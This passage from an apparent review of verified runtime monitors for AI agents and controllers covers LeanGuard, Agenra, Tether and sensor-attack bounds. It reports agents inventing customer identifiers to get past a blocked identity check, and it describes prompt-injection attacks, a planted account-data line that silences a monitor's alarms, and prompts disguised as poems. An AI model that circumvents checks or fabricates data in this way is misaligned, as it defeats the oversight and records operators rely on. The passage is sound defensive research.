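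In Sankar and colleagues' example, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent asks to spend 70 more. The total would be 130, so LeanGuard denies the call. If the candidate repairs are 60, 50, 40 and 30, in order of preference, the first two would still exceed the budget. The third brings the total to exactly 100, so Lean returns 40 with a proof that the policy allows it. As in KeYmaera X, a small core checks the proof, so a bug in the search can't produce a forbidden repair.

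An amount of 40 may be acceptable for buying advertising, but it is useless for paying a bill of 70. EditOK has to distinguish these cases, but the proof can't show that the designer described the user's intent correctly.

This is a verified steering function, but its guarantee is weaker than a shield's. A shield always has a safe action to substitute inside its winning region, while Lean tries at most 32 candidates and may find nothing, in which case the denial stands. A repair is also proved only for the moment Lean found it. If another process spends 10 units in the meantime, 40 is too much, so the repaired call must go through the admission check again. A confirmation covers only the exact arguments the customer approved, so the customer would also have to approve any repaired call that needs consent.

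LeanGuard does not yet run this search while an agent is working. Sankar and colleagues tested the search afterwards on the 1,613 calls the policy had denied in their τ²-bench experiments. Only 252 of the denials came from wrong argument values, the kind an edit can fix. In the rest, the agent needed a different tool (534), an earlier step such as identifying the customer (298), the customer's approval (185), or no call at all (344).

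Lean proved a repair for 88 of the 252 denials, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. Of these repairs, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method and 18 paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate. The search therefore works well where a designer has foreseen the mistake and listed the likely fixes. For 47 denials, the search had no candidates to try.

In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later found the same repair by itself, and it completed the task in 16 of those. It completed the task in only 7 of the other 66. This suggests the repairs are useful, but agents that can correct their own mistakes are probably better at the rest of the task too. Only a live test can show how much a repair helps an agent that would not have found it.

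### Benefits and costs

The experiments used five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. On τ²-bench, each model attempted 278 tasks without a guard, with LeanGuard giving bare denials, and with LeanGuard giving reasons and hints. The second benchmark, DTap, tests how well agents resist prompt injection. In a direct attack, the user's own message contains the malicious request, and in an indirect attack, the agent encounters it in data from a tool.

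| | No guard | LeanGuard, bare denials | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: forbidden calls that ran | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | not tested | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | not tested | 3.8% |
| DTap: legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | not tested | 12.5% |

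The zeros in the first row follow from the design, because "forbidden" there means forbidden by LeanGuard's own policy. The 33 forbidden calls, which occurred in 28 of 1,390 conversations, are a minimum because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether customers had consented. With feedback, the agents completed about 25 fewer tasks than without a guard, which could be due to chance. The drop with bare denials was larger and statistically significant.

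Feedback helped because agents without it often repeated the same forbidden call. Feedback reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 and increased the number of denied actions that agents later completed, after meeting the missing requirement, from 34 to 48.

A language model judged the conversations against the original policy text and still found violations in 6.5% of those with feedback, compared with 9.7% of those without a guard. Some of the reported violations were the judge's mistakes, since it couldn't see all the evidence LeanGuard used. Others were real violations that the Lean policy has no rule for, such as handing a customer to a human agent too early.

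The DTap figures need more caution. Sankar and colleagues let the agents read data but not change anything, so an agent asked to book a trip could not do so. In the travel, finance and legal tasks, successful direct attacks and completed legitimate tasks both fell to zero, as they would with a monitor that refused every call. The telecom results are more informative because legitimate telecom tasks rarely require changes. There, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while the success rate of legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%.

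In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard had allowed no tool call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's reply, for instance a wrong bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis, and a monitor for tool calls can't prevent that kind of harm.

### Checks that raise task success

Reddy and colleagues found a case in which simple checks improved performance, although monitors usually reduce it somewhat. They added four short programs, called gates, to τ²-bench's airline tasks. Each gate reads the database before a change and rejects the call if it breaks a particular rule, for example by cancelling an ineligible reservation. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. They repeated the experiment with new random seeds and three times as many runs, and the gain was almost the same, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

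The gates helped because a forbidden change often ruins the task. An agent can't easily restore a booking it has wrongly cancelled, but if a gate rejects the cancellation, the agent can still do the right thing. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. The cancellation gate checks the database rather than relying on what the customer says. Two models with gates handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, while no setup without gates did so in more than one of 16.

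The gain was concentrated in the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. Similar gates brought no improvement on τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden requests. LeanGuard's results loosely fit this pattern. With feedback, its agents' completion rate rose by 2.4 percentage points on the airline tasks and fell by 7.9 points on the retail tasks.

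Reddy and colleagues provide no proofs for their gates. This matters because an audit found that only 2 of the baggage-allowance gate's 42 rejections were correct, although all 161 of the cancellation gate's were. The researchers credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement, but the evidence for this is mixed. Removing the cancellation gate from a set of five lowered the success rate by only 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6.

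The gates also allow a call if their own code crashes, whereas LeanGuard blocks it. Allowing the call avoids needless refusals, but a bug can let a forbidden change through unnoticed.

### Permissions that run out

Some permissions, such as permission to send one email, run out with use. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) show in *Agenra* that such permissions make policies hard to change safely.

Suppose an agent has two permissions, one to delete file B once and one to delete file A once. The monitor checks them in that order and uses up the first one that fits, so the agent can delete A and then B. Now someone widens the first permission to cover either file. When the agent deletes A, the monitor uses up the widened permission. The remaining one covers only A, so the agent can delete A again but can no longer delete B. The change only added permission, yet it blocked a legitimate job and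 allowed a forbidden one.

Agenra is a policy language with a monitor whose core is written and verified in Lean. An action needs permission from two lists, one for the user and one for the application. Agenra counts the action against both lists before the tool runs and doesn't reverse the count if the tool fails, because an email that seemed to fail may still have gone out. When a person has to approve a call, the approval covers only that exact call and works once.

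Its main theorem is about policy revisions. A revision preserves existing jobs if every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed is still allowed under the new one, provided the tools return the same results. To prove this, it is enough to find a relation between the old and new usage counters such that whenever the old policy allows a call, the new one does too, and the counters are still related after the call. By induction, the new policy then allows every sequence that the old one allowed, whatever its length.

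Raising a quota always meets this condition, using the relation that each new permission has at least as many uses left as the old one in the same position. If the old policy charges position j for a call, the new policy charges the first fitting permission with uses left, which is at a position k no later than j.

- If k = j, both policies lose one use there, and the new one still has at least as many.
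- If k comes before j, the old permission at k must have run out, or the old policy would have charged it. The new one can spend a use and still have no fewer than zero. At j, only the old policy loses a use.

Agenra certifies other revisions by searching for a suitable relation, which Lean then checks. The researchers tested Agenra on 51 revisions they had written. It certified all 21 that preserved existing jobs and none of the 30 that broke one.

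A revision that preserves every job can still be unsafe. For example, raising the email quota from one to two preserves every job but also allows a second email. Agenra can look for such problems by exploring every sequence of calls up to a given length in a model of the application, but this slows quickly as the length increases. For a task in which an agent sends part of a report to one recipient, exploring sequences of up to six events took 0.8 seconds, and exploring sequences of up to eight took 154 seconds.

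The proofs assume the agent makes one call at a time. They also rely on unverified Python code, which translates the policy and passes calls between Lean and the tools.

In live tests with an earlier version of the policy, planted instructions made an unguarded Qwen model send the confidential report in 15 of 20 attempts. With Agenra, it never did. The researchers' handwritten guard worked equally well, so these tests don't show an advantage for the verified core. The attacks also diverted the model from its task, and it delivered the correct report in only 5 of 20 attempts, with or without a guard.

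### Policies that keep an invariant

LeanGuard's theorem would also hold for a policy with a loophole. For example, a policy might forbid uploading a confidential file but allow copying it and uploading the copy. A monitor could enforce that policy perfectly and still let the file's contents leak. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove that a policy has no such loophole.

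Tether, which is also written in Lean, describes an agent's behaviour with 11 abstract actions, such as read, write, copy and upload. Each file is labelled Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in increasing order of sensitivity. The agent also has a label, which records the highest sensitivity level of the information it has read. Labels move with the data, so if the agent copies a Sensitive inventory into a Public report, the report becomes Sensitive. A command to upload the report, which was allowed before the copy, then fails.

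If several rules apply to an action, a single denial blocks it. A policy can also "require" another policy, and then both must allow the action, or "grant" another, which matters only when none of the first policy's own rules apply. Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that no added rule can cancel a denial, that nothing can bypass a required policy, and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. In Agenra, by contrast, the order of the permissions can decide whether a job succeeds. In Tether, a denied action also leaves all the labels unchanged.

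Sistla and colleagues also proved seven invariants for a policy with 24 rules, all of which hold over sequences of any length. One is that an agent that starts without Secret information never obtains any. The part of the proof about the agent's label, T, is a short induction. Suppose T is at most Sensitive.

1. If the agent reads a file, T becomes the higher of T and the file's label. The policy allows the read only if the file is at most Sensitive, so T is still at most Sensitive.
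2. The same holds when the agent receives data from the network.
3. No other action changes T.

Copying a Secret file under another name doesn't help the agent, because the copy is Secret too.

Another invariant is that once the agent has read anything Sensitive, Secret or from an untrusted source, the policy denies every attempt to obtain administrator rights. T never decreases, so this restriction lasts for the rest of the session, even if the agent no longer needs the information.

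These invariants play the same role as R in the basic safety theorem. They show that the specification implies safety, which is a different claim from LeanGuard's. A language model wrote the proofs and Lean checked them. If the model finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, it remains unknown whether the specification implies safety.

The theorem covers abstract actions. It applies to a real command only if Tether has correctly determined which files the command reads and writes.

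### Timed rules and trustworthy records

A more general language for rules about the past already exists. Metric first-order temporal logic can refer to particular data, such as "this payee", and to periods of time. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied it to recorded agent behaviour. One of their rules reports a violation when

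export(o) ∧ ¬ONCE[0, 24] consent(o),

which means that the agent exports an object o without consent for o in the last 24 hours. If the user consents at hour 0, an export at hour 12 is fine and an export at hour 48 is a violation. If the user consents again at hour 50, an export at hour 60 is fine.

The researchers used MonPoly, an established monitor for this logic, and VeriMon, a counterpart whose algorithm has a machine-checked correctness proof in Isabelle/HOL. Both accept the same formulas, so an engineer can switch to the verified version without rewriting the policy. Both monitors raised an alarm on the same 347 of 483 recorded attacks from the STAC benchmark, in which harmless-looking calls combine to cause harm. This agreement is good evidence that MonPoly evaluates the formula correctly.

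The formulas themselves were too crude for a live guard. They required approval before any risky action, such as a payment, a deletion or an export. On recordings from another benchmark, AgentDojo, they detected 70.1% of successful attacks but also raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs. AgentDojo lets the user send only one message, at the start, so the user can't approve a proposed action, and a rule that requires approval for payments blocks all of them.

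More specific rules did better. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that flags only transfers to payees absent from the account's earlier data. Compared with the general payment rule, it cut alarms in harmless runs from 44% to 24%, but detection of attacks also fell from 79.2% to 70%.

The new rule introduced a weakness, because an attacker can make an unknown payee look familiar by planting one line that looks like account data. In the researchers' test, such a line silenced 94% of the rule's alarms. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. After this change, the planted line silenced no alarms, and the rule detected as many attacks as before. LeanGuard and Agenra guard against the same trick by taking facts only from designated sources. None of these defences helps if an attacker controls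 the source itself, because the monitor then applies a correct rule to false facts.

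## What the proofs assume and where the cases differ

"Verified" covers very different amounts of work in the eight cases.

| Case | Source of the specification | How the monitor is made | Steering function | What a machine has checked | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | Engineer's model and safety theorem | A prover reduces the model to arithmetic | Draining, supplied by the designer | The model is safe, and the monitor matches it | Limited disturbance, timely checks |
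| Ground robot | Engineer's model and safety theorem | The same method, then compilation | Stopping or full braking | The whole chain from model to machine code | Correct sensors and drivers, isolated memory |
| Shielded learner | Temporal-logic rules and an abstraction | An algorithm solves a game | Any action that stays in the winning region | The winning region, by exhaustive calculation | The abstraction covers every real outcome |
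| Taxiing aircraft | Written requirements | Stepwise refinement | Slowing or halting | Refinement steps and contracts between parts | True error bounds, working brakes |
| Surveillance drone | Programmer's declaration | A compiler generates the switch | One safe controller per module | Declared periods and message channels | Correct safe regions, processes that run on time |
| Collision avoidance | Separation rule and list of manoeuvres | Formulas derived by hand | A manoeuvre whose formula holds | The altitude and separation formulas | Accurate sensors, pilots who comply |
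| Stored backups | Temporal rule or forbidden states | Prediction at every step | The last plan that passed | Each plan, while the system runs | Predictions that enclose the real motion |
| Language-model agent | Company policy, rewritten in Lean | Evaluator written in Lean | Refusal or a repaired call | The evaluator matches the policy's logic | Faithful records, no unmonitored route |

Only the ground robot's proof covers the machine code, and only the shield comes with a steering function that needs no separate proof. The assumptions are more alike, since every proof assumes that the monitor's information is correct or that its error has a known limit.

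### When a monitor can know the state

An attacker who controls some of the sensors can break that assumption. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) works out how many corrupted sensors a monitor can tolerate in a mobile network where a learned controller balances the load between cells. The monitor relies partly on reports from phones, which anyone who owns enough phones can influence.

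Suppose a car has identical distance sensors and an attacker may control at most one of them. If there are two sensors, and one reads 2 metres and the other 10, the monitor can't determine which reading is true. If a third sensor also reads 10, the monitor can conclude that 10 is right, because the two sensors that agree can't both be corrupted. In general, a monitor needs 2q + 1 such sensors to tolerate q corrupted ones.

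Real sensors measure different things, and a series of readings can reveal more than a single one, as when positions over time reveal speed. Al-Eryani therefore uses a more general condition from control theory. A plant is k-sparse observable if the remaining readings over time still determine its full state after any k measurement channels are removed. A plant with three identical distance sensors is 2-sparse observable, but one with only two is not.

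The theorem concerns a monitor that does not interfere with the AI controller until the plant has left an agreed region, called the trigger set. The theorem assumes noiseless measurements and an immediate reaction. Such a monitor can guarantee safety against every attack on up to q channels if and only if the plant is 2q-sparse observable.

The number is 2q because an attacker who controls q channels only has to make a safe state and an unsafe state indistinguishable. Suppose the two states differ only in the readings of 2q channels, and the plant is in the unsafe one. The attacker makes q of those channels show the safe state, while the other q correctly show the unsafe one. The monitor would receive the same readings if the plant were in the safe state and the other q channels were corrupt, so a monitor that must not interrupt the safe state can't interrupt the unsafe one either. Faster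 computers or better software wouldn't help. This part of the theorem also assumes that the AI controller can drive the plant into the hidden unsafe state, which may be impossible in a plant with few actuators.

A monitor can tolerate more corrupted channels than the basic condition suggests, because it needs only the part of the state that matters for safety. In Al-Eryani's six-cell network, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel if it had to determine the load in every cell, two if only one cell mattered, and three if only the total load mattered. Other choices, such as three neighbouring cells, brought no gain.

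Trusted sensors can help even more. Base stations contain counters that phones can't forge. With two of these counters, the network still tolerated only one corrupted channel, but three determined the full state by themselves, so all six phone-derived channels could be corrupt at once.

A monitor can also assume the worst. If sensors report distances of 2 and 10 metres, it acts as if the distance were 2. This keeps the car safe, but lets the attacker stop it at any time by reporting a short distance. In a simulation with a safety limit of 1, a monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation let the load deviation reach 52.9. A worst-case monitor held it to 0.58 by switching to the fallback at step 13. The controller therefore needs sparse observability to keep doing its job during an attack, but a monitor can keep the system safe without it by giving up availability.

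Noise adds a margin. If each of the three distance sensors can be off by 0.1 metres, two explanations of the same readings can differ by 0.2 metres, so the monitor needs that much extra room. In general, the worst-case monitor never interrupts needlessly if

γ ≥ 2v/(τ − τ₀),

where v limits the noise, τ₀ is the edge of the region in which the controller should run freely, and τ is the point at which the monitor intervenes. The margin γ measures how strongly the readings that remain after the removal of any 2q channels respond to a change in the safety-relevant quantity. It is 1 for the three distance sensors.

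Designers should calculate this margin instead of only checking whether the plant is observable. When Al-Eryani fitted a model to recorded data with an error of about 0.14%, the yes-or-no test gave a tolerance of three corrupted channels when the true number was one, while the margin barely changed. The theorem also assumes a linear plant and an attacker who always corrupts the same channels.

Sensor errors are easier to handle when they stay within a known range. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex, the method behind the water tank's monitor, to quantities that the system can't measure exactly. The new monitor checks whether some true values within the sensor's error range could have produced the readings under the model. The offline proof must show that the controller preserves the invariant for every true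 value in that range.

In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, an intruder aircraft flies at constant speed, measured with an error of at most 0.1. Two readings can then differ by at most 0.2. A monitor that compares only consecutive readings would accept 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70, because neither step exceeds 0.2. But the first reading means the true speed is between 0.35 and 0.55, and the second means it is between 0.50 and 0.70, so together they leave only 0.50 to 0.55. The third reading requires a speed of at least 0.60, so no constant speed fits all three. They also derive a rolling monitor that carries such ranges forward and detects this kind of drift.

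Both monitors provably preserve the safety invariant as long as sensor error stays within its stated bound. An attacker can violate that condition without setting off the monitor by reporting false values that fit the model. As with the ground robot, recovery is guaranteed when the monitor rejects a command, but not when the plant has departed from the model. In that case the fallback would have to start before the departure, but a real monitor detects the departure only after it has happened.

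### Rules that are well formed but wrong

A monitor with perfect information can still enforce the wrong rule. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that translating requirements into formal language is the main bottleneck. Their central figures come from a benchmark in which language models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal planning language. GPT-4o's translations were well formed 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best model trained for the task got the meaning right 34.2% of the time.

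These percentages say little about current systems. GPT-4o is far behind today's models, a planning problem isn't a safety rule, and Dantas and colleagues themselves give the result their lowest rating for certainty. The type of error is still worth worrying about, because a syntax checker can't find it. Take the requirement "every cancellation needs a confirmation". A plausible translation is

G(cancel → F confirm),

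where F means "now or at some later step". This formula lets the agent cancel first and ask afterwards. The intended rule is

G(cancel → ONCE confirm),

which requires the confirmation to exist already.

People make these mistakes too, as with the misused "until" in the taxiing aircraft's heading rule.

The best reply is that people can review the rules once, before anything runs, as they did with the rules that a language model drafted for LeanGuard. The model's error rate then describes the drafts, and the monitor applies the corrected rules to every call without further translation. Zheng and colleagues recommend the same division of labour for robots and vehicles, where language models may propose specifications but engineers should check that each one is satisfiable, traces back to a requirement and matches the system's observed behaviour. Testing the faulty cancellation rule on a recording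 in which the agent cancels first and asks later would quickly reveal the mistake.

This reply is convincing for a short policy that rarely changes. It is much weaker for an agent that translates a new rule for every task, because nobody reviews the translation before the monitor uses it. Reviewers can also overlook a missing rule, as happened with LeanGuard's policy on handing customers to human agents. Some translation tools ask the user about ambiguous wording or break long requirements into simpler ones. Dantas and colleagues report that both techniques reduce errors but don't guarantee a correct translation.

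### The verifier tax

Correct rules can still leave an agent unable to finish its work. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. They call this gap the verifier tax.

The agents failed mainly because they kept looking for ways around the block. When they couldn't pass an identity check, they invented customer identifiers, and when the monitor blocked those, they invented more. Dantas and colleagues suggest that a refusal may put a model in a situation that was rare in its training, where it makes more mistakes, which lead to still less familiar situations. For a model with an error rate of ε per step, mistakes over T steps could then grow like T²ε instead of Tε. With an error rate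 of 1% and 20 steps, that is about 4 mistakes instead of about 0.2, ignoring constant factors. None of the reviewed studies tested this explanation.

The evidence for the tax comes from one study of two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and the survey rates its certainty as very low. A completion rate below 5% doesn't by itself show that the monitor caused the failures, because weak agents fail at many tasks without a monitor.

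Other systems have gained from enforcement. Agent-C, which Dantas and colleagues also review, checks temporal rules while the model is writing a tool call and steers it towards a call that complies. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and its task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%. ProbGuard learns from past runs how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65%, with 80.4% of tasks completed. The airline gates described earlier also raised task success, but LeanGuard's feedback slightly lowered it.

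The comparison is imperfect because the models and tasks differ, but it fits the distinction between a monitor and a steering function. A monitor that only refuses leaves the agent to find a permitted action. Agent-C supplies one, as a shield does for a learning agent. Refusal works when the agent can recover or when doing nothing is acceptable. Otherwise, designers should put as much effort into the steering function as into the monitor.

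### What the NIST proof shows

On 9 June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev. According to the announcement, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make an AI system break its rules. If this applied to every kind of safeguard, it would seem to rule out most of the guarantees in the table. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) includes safety interlocks, approval workflows and policy engines among the guardrails.

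The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem due to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It considers a policy that blocks infinitely many prompts, and a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. The unprovable statement has the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". The argument goes like this:

1. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
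2. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. It stops when the checker accepts the statement for some x, and outputs that x.
3. This program needs only enough space for the search routine and the number n. If the routine takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, which takes 20 bits to write down, the program has 10,020 bits.
4. If the program ever stopped, a program much shorter than n bits would have produced x, and the statement about x would be false. So the checker never accepts such a statement, although infinitely many of them are true.

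The theorem shows that some facts about the shortest descriptions of blocked prompts have no proof that the checker can accept. It doesn't show that any harmful prompt gets through, because Vassilev defines the prompts in the argument as those that the policy deems unacceptable and blocks. The paper's only step from the theorem to the claim that some prompts will evade any policy is a single sentence of prose.

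A policy that blocks every prompt containing the letter "e" covers infinitely many prompts, and the theorem applies to them, yet a one-line program enforces the policy perfectly. The version of the theorem for prompts of limited length has a further problem, because in one of its two cases the statement that the checker fails to accept is false, so it can't be the unprovable truth that the theorem is supposed to provide.

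The practical warning is still sound without Gödel, because attackers can hide a request in a poem, a role-play or a drawing made of letters, and nobody has a complete formal definition of a harmful request. NIST advises organisations to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds, which is good advice for any filter that has to judge what a text means.

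A proof about a fixed property at a fixed interface is a different kind of claim. LeanGuard checks whether a proposed refund has a matching confirmation in the records. This takes a short calculation whatever the customer or attacker wrote, and LeanGuard doesn't have to recognise a malicious prompt to do it. If an attack on the model succeeds, the monitor faces a hostile AI controller, which the safety theorem already allows for. So the two results don't conflict, but the theorem guarantees only the property it names, which is why harmful replies still got past LeanGuard.

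*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a limit that does apply to some monitors. In the paper, a gatekeeper reads a program written by an AI assistant and decides whether it may run. One such program looks for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when the paper appeared. Pérez-Acle then replaces the search with arbitrary computations to show that no system of checkable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones.

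A runtime monitor avoids this problem by letting the program search indefinitely and stopping it if it attempts the forbidden action. This works only for safety properties, and only where the monitor can intercept the action.

The gatekeeper can also make its task easier by approving a smaller set of programs. Pérez-Acle points out that it needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden one. For instance, it could admit only programs that contain no call to the forbidden function and no means of creating one. Most of the monitors in the table make the same compromise.

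### Why monitor and controller must fail separately

Suppose a vision-based controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 runs, and its monitor misses one dangerous error in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, an undetected error occurs about once in a million runs. If low sun causes a tenth of the controller's errors and also prevents the monitor from detecting them, an undetected error occurs about once in 10,000 runs, a hundred times as often.

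Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that engineers should trust the AI component as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems built by conventional methods. They acknowledge that this is hard when the guard also has to perceive the world. A guard that keeps a self-driving car away from other vehicles has to detect those vehicles, which usually takes machine learning. The taxiing aircraft was an easier case because GPS could give its position without the camera, whereas no comparable signal gives a car the position of every pedestrian.

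They address this by layering the guards. The first guard may use AI for perception, simpler or differently designed guards check that one, and the innermost guard uses no AI. Each layer can also restrict the conditions in which the system may operate. Zheng and colleagues add that a perception component should report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so that the monitor doesn't treat a guess as a fact.

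Shared computers create another dependence. The surveillance drone crashed in simulation because the operating system ran its safe controller late. The ground robot's proof requires memory that the untrusted controller can't overwrite. Language models can also share weaknesses. Dantas and colleagues note that a model that produces an unsafe plan can also justify that plan when asked to review it. A second copy of the model that reads the same planted instructions is therefore a poor monitor.

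Agreement between several agents isn't enough either. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scores five agents in a mobile network by how well their reports match what the others expect. When one agent was wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. When an attacker corrupted the measurements that the agents relied on, every agent accurately reported the measurements it received, no score fell below 0.48, and the load deviation rose to 35 times the safety limit. A monitor of this kind can't tolerate a single corrupted channel, because the attacker can corrupt everything it reads.

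If an attacker could corrupt every untrusted channel, the trusted channels alone have to reveal the safety-relevant state. Their placement can matter as much as their number. In the six-cell network, the monitor could tolerate two corrupted channels when two counters were in neighbouring cells, but only one when the counters were as far apart as possible. The pattern may reverse in another network, so engineers have to calculate the best positions for each network.
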